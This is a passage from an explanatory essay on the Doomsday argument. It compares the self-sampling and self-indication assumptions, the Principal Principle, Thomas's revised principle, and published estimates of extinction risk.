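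Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, also complains about how much depends on the class, and rejects the argument without mentioning indeterminism. He describes some tiny universes with four places and five moments. In one, a single human appears and soon dies. In another, three humans live before life ends, and in a third, those three are followed by four posthumans. An observer who starts by thinking all the universes equally likely, and then learns only that a human exists at a certain place at the third moment, should give early doom a probability of one in three.

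A doomsday reasoner would divide each universe's probability among the members of the reference class. If the class is humans alone, the probability of early doom rises to 60%. If it also includes posthumans, the probability is 68% (Hanson prints 72%, but his fractions do not add up to that). Adding monkeys lowers it to 32%, slightly below its starting value. Hanson found no satisfactory principle for choosing between these classes, and he also doubted that a description of the universe should include which person you turned out to be.

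Narrowing the reference class is also risky, because it could lose uses of SSA that Bostrom wanted to keep. In 2001 he considered it an open question whether a modified rule could avoid the strange results in Eden and preserve all of those uses. By his 2002 book, he thought he had a theory that could. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, therefore argue that one can consistently reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument. They call the Doomsday argument inconclusive, and Bostrom's theory still allows a reference class of all observers. Someone willing to accept the serpent's advice can keep that class and go on using SSA as before.

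## Known chances, unknown dangers and the estimate of extinction risk

The serpent's advice seems absurd largely because Eve has good statistics about pregnancy and SSA requires her to override them. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule for people who know the odds, the Principal Principle: if you know the objective chance of an outcome, your credence in it should normally equal that chance. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues, in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, write the rule as:

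P(A | XE) = x

Here X is the statement that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any other evidence that is consistent with X and "admissible" at that time. The results of earlier tosses of a fair coin are admissible, but a glimpse of the coin after it lands is not, because it gives you information about the result beyond its chance.

Suppose the short future in the running example, with 200 billion people in all instead of 200 trillion, has a known chance of 5%. If birth rank is admissible, your credence in the short future should stay at 5% after you learn your rank. SSA raises it to 98%, so anyone who wants to keep both SSA and the rule that credence should match known chance has to argue that birth rank is inadmissible.

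### Quantum Joe

Bostrom makes that argument in his 2001 paper, using a character called Quantum Joe. Joe has discovered that he is the only observer in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that will output a digit from 0 to 9, each with a one in ten chance. Any digit except 0 will set off a second machine that makes ten thousand clones of him. A 0 will destroy that machine, and Joe will be the only observer who ever exists.

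Joe is certain to be the first observer, but under SSA he must ask how likely a random observer is to be first. The probability is 1 if the device outputs a zero and 1 in 10,001 if it does not. So:

P(zero, given that Joe is first) = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10,001) ≈ 0.999

Joe should therefore be 99.9% confident of a result that he knows has a 10% chance, before he has even switched on the device.

Bostrom replies that Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers is inadmissible. Chances summarize patterns in the world, and those patterns do not include which person Joe happens to be, so this knowledge can make his credence differ from the chance. Bostrom still calls the result deeply counterintuitive.

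The reply is consistent, but it gives little independent reason to believe that Joe has inadmissible evidence. Joe has seen no trace of the result. Someone outside his reference class who knew every fact about the world that Joe knows should put the probability of a zero at 10%, and SSA itself is the only reason to treat Joe differently.

### Thomas's revised principle

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, reformulates the Principal Principle so that it still applies to people who know who they are. In the puzzle that motivates the change, Suzy is about to toss a fair coin and names whichever side will come up "Topper". She is certain that Topper will come up, yet Topper is either heads or tails, and each has a chance of one half. Thomas therefore limits the principle to outcomes describable without such names and without words like "I" and "now".

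Your evidence is another matter. If it too had to leave out "I" and "now", the principle would apply only to someone with no idea who they were or when they lived. Thomas instead applies it to people whose evidence picks out exactly one person and time in every outcome that is still possible. For them:

credence in H, given E and "I am G" = chance of H, given E

In Thomas's doomsday case, humanity has an even chance of totaling 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. Exactly one person has that rank in either case, so the principle applies and your credence in the smaller total should remain one half. By the same reasoning, your credence in the smaller total stays at 5% in the running example, and Joe's credence in a zero stays at 10%.

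Learning your birth rank multiplies the odds of the short future by 1,000, so if you end up giving it a 5% chance, you must have begun about 99.995% confident of the long future. Thomas grants that this initial confidence is ridiculously high, but points out that having no idea where you are in history is also a ridiculous position. None of us has ever been in that position, so it seems better to trust the principle in ordinary circumstances and accept odd results in that one.

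Lewis himself took Bostrom's side in a similar case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes on Monday whatever the result, and if it was tails she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. Lewis thought that when she learns it is Monday, she gains inadmissible evidence about the coin. Thomas finds this hard to justify, because she then knows what day it is, just as she did on Sunday, and should be 50% confident of heads both times. It follows that when she first wakes, before she learns the day, her credence in heads should be one third.

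Thomas's principle does not require an indeterministic world. A coin toss described in everyday terms can have a one-half chance of heads even if a complete description of every particle would settle the result. A player in the Shooting Room can therefore keep to an estimate of 1 in 36 whether or not the dice are deterministic. As Hanson had suspected, knowing the odds justifies this estimate, a role Leslie had given to indeterminism.

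### Why SIA gives the same answer

SIA, as noted earlier, also brings the figure back to 5%, and it does so without mentioning chance. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, multiplies the starting probability of each future by the number of people in it and then by the probability of having your particular rank:

Short future: 0.05 × 200 billion × (1 ÷ 200 billion) = 0.05

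Long future: 0.95 × 200 trillion × (1 ÷ 200 trillion) = 0.95

The two adjustments cancel exactly, whatever the totals are and whether or not anything has settled which one will come about.

Olum defends the first adjustment by arguing that our existence, unlike George's place in the executioner's game, was not guaranteed, so it is like being picked from a large pool. He also suspects that Leslie's view comes from the difficulty of giving anyone a random place in a group whose size is still unsettled.

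The many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory raises a further problem for any view that ties the doomsday shift to determinism. On this interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and the theory is deterministic. If such an event decides between the short future and the long one, both populations exist. Olum notes that defenders of the Doomsday argument agree that the argument then fails, so there is no shift even though the world is deterministic.

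The usual objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's reasoning, though he allows that theories describing larger universes might deserve less initial credence.

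*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues, on the contrary, that rejecting SIA is worse. Suppose a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, produces 47, and there are few other threats. Without SIA, one should expect a 47. With the totals from the running example, the probability of a 47 rises from 2% to about 95%.

Thomas's principle also keeps the figure at 2%, and for outcomes with known chances it requires the same weighting towards large populations as SIA. But no chance process selected the true theory of physics, so the principle does not lead to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. It does have a milder version of the problem. Thomas accepts that we should strongly favour a long future if it would contain a million sets of people in exactly our situation, since we could not tell which set we were in.

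### Leslie's middle view in numbers

Leslie gave no calculation for his intermediate position, so the model and numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose you are 60% confident that a long future is as good as determined and 5% confident that a short one is. The remaining 35% is your confidence that the matter is still open, in which case the chance of an early end is 5%. Your total estimate of the chance of an early end is then 5% plus 5% of 35%, or 6.75%.

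Your birth rank is 1,000 times likelier on the settled short future than on the settled long one. But how likely is it if the future is open? The answer makes an enormous difference:

| How birth rank bears on the open case | Settled long | Settled short | Open | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before considering birth rank | 60% | 5% | 35% | 6.75% |
| As likely as on the settled short future | 0.1% | 12.5% | 87.4% | 17% |
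| The open case keeps its 35% | 0.8% | 64.2% | 35% | 66% |
| As unlikely as on the settled long future | 1.2% | 98.1% | 0.7% | 98% |

In every row the chance of an early end within the open case stays at 5%, as Leslie wanted. Even keeping the open case at 35% assumes that your rank is about 8% as likely there as on the settled short future. A defender of the 17% figure could say that if the future is open, you could only have been one of the people born so far, so an early rank is unsurprising. As explained earlier, Leslie cannot use SSA's averaging method to supply the likelihood of your rank in the open case. Until someone finds another way to supply it, Leslie's view is compatible with almost any risk above 17%.

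### When nobody knows the odds

The Principal Principle applies only if you know the chances. Hanson raised the harder case in his 1996 message. Two dice decide each group's fate, but the game may stop on a double six or on any double. The two rules are equally likely to be in force, and nobody in the room can tell which is. (Hanson's players win when the game stops. Here they die, as in Leslie's story.)

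Suppose you can see from the size of the crowd that yours is the fifth group. Four throws must already have been safe, and the probability of that is (35/36)⁴, or 0.893, under the double-six rule and (5/6)⁴, or 0.482, under the other. Ordinary updating gives:

P(double-six rule) = 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.482) ≈ 0.65

You should be 65% confident of the safer rule, and your risk on the next throw is about 7.6%.

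Doomsday reasoning instead favors the deadlier rule. The last group always contains about 90% of the players, and a game that has reached the fifth group is more likely to stop there if any double is fatal. If you treat yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever play, and reject SIA, the deadlier rule has a probability of about 76%. Even if you then leave the chance of a fatal throw under each rule unchanged, your risk on the next throw is about 13%. Hanson guessed that Leslie's bias would appear when players could see the size of their group, but he left the details for others to work out. The bias does appear under SSA, but not under ordinary updating.

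The Principal Principle settles this disagreement only if a chance event, such as a coin toss, selected the rule. In that case, Thomas's version supports the 65% figure. If the rule is just an unknown fact, there is no objective chance to which you could match your credence.

In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott tries to extend the lesson of known chances to unknown ones. In his example, a quantum event has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, and he says that departing from 50% amounts to believing in miracles. He argues that doomsday reasoning would lower the estimated risk, because it predicts that humanity will last longer than a few days. The standard update would instead raise the estimate, since an immediate end gives the smallest possible total number of humans, but this would conflict with physics just as badly.

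Northcott then argues that we should keep to a less certain estimate too. If you have seen ten tosses of a possibly biased coin instead of a hundred, you know less about the bias, but you still have no reason to depart from the estimate that the tosses support. This argument is less persuasive, because a defender of the Doomsday argument regards birth rank as further evidence, like an eleventh toss, and whether it is evidence is the point in dispute. Northcott does allow that doomsday reasoning could set the initial probabilities before any other evidence comes in, but he suspects that everything we have since learned about asteroids, volcanoes and wars would far outweigh them.

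### How much of the danger is chance?

Most uncertainty about extinction looks more like Hanson's unknown rule than like Joe's device. When astronomers give an asteroid a 50% probability of hitting the Earth, the doubt comes mainly from imprecise measurements of its path. The accelerator disaster that Leslie feared depends on a fixed fact about physics. A nuclear war may depend partly on chance, but nobody knows its objective chance the way a gambler knows the odds of a double six.

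Thomas has a reply that does not depend on known chances. The people who estimate these dangers already know roughly when they live. If 5% is a reasonable estimate of extinction risk for them, it already takes their place in history into account, and updating on birth rank would count the same evidence twice. The shift is justified only if 5% is the estimate of someone who has no idea when they live, and it is hard to say what such a person should believe. This reply seems to defend most real estimates better than an appeal to indeterminism does.

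Whether physical indeterminism reaches events as large as wars and epidemics is also disputed. Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Reframing the Free Will Debate* that it does. They reject what they call near-determinism, the idea that quantum chance disappears in everyday objects or only occasionally disturbs them. On their reading of quantum physics, a system's state is never exact enough to determine a single future, and complex systems such as people have innumerable possible futures. Other interpretations, including many worlds, lack this kind of indeterminism.

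Even if Potter and colleagues are right, nearly all of those possible futures might still be long. Anyone using indeterminism against Leslie's warning about a settled long future would need evidence that chance events could easily make the difference between survival and extinction.

### Published estimates

Leslie's own figures are well below what the running example might suggest. In February 1996 he wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and that the Doomsday argument led him to raise it to 40%. His book was a little more hopeful. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a Times Higher Education review by the engineer Ronald Bracewell, quotes him as putting the probability of avoiding extinction over the same period at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves a risk of at least 30%, and Leslie said privately that indeterminism had held his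 estimate at 30%.

Going from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13, and going to 30% multiplies them by about 8, compared with 1,000 in the running example. These factors are smaller partly because surviving for five centuries does not require trillions of descendants. The book also contains sample calculations in which, according to Northcott, the risk of an early end rises from 1% to 50% or even 99%. Bracewell complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie reported only what he felt "inclined to say" and did not combine the separate risks mathematically. Readers therefore cannot work out how much he lowered his estimate to allow for indeterminism.

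Franceschi reaches a probability of one in four for a frightening doomsday by halving twice. He first gives equal weight to the urn filled all at once and the urn that may receive more balls later. He then splits the first case equally between a future in which a more advanced human subspecies succeeds ours and one in which none does. The second halving is unrelated to indeterminism, and he has no more evidence for it than for the first.

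The result is also not really an estimate of extinction risk. It would be one in four however dangerous the world was, because Franceschi counts one case as simply frightening and the others as reassuring. But an early end is not certain with the urn filled all at once, and the ordinary risk remains with the other urn. If you gave the two urns equal weight in the running example, your risk would be halfway between 98% and 5%, or about 52%.

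Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, calculates a risk of about 0.2% a year, or 13% over the twenty-first century. He assumes that about 100 billion people have been born so far, give or take a factor of three, and that births continue at 140 million a year. He also treats us as random observers from among all the civilizations in the universe, and assumes that civilization sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small civilizations and few huge ones. For a given birth rank, the median forecast is that about as many people will be born as have been born already, which would take roughly 700 years. The calculation uses no evidence about particular threats.

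Simpson says that his result is the same under SSA and SIA, which seems to contradict the exact cancellation. He gets this result because he treats the total number of observers in the universe as independent of how large civilizations tend to be. If civilizations are larger, there must then be fewer of them, and so fewer people with a rank like ours. Larger civilizations do not add observers overall, so SIA does not make them more probable. If we instead hold the number of civilizations fixed, larger ones mean more observers overall, SIA raises their probability in proportion, and the shift towards a short future disappears again.
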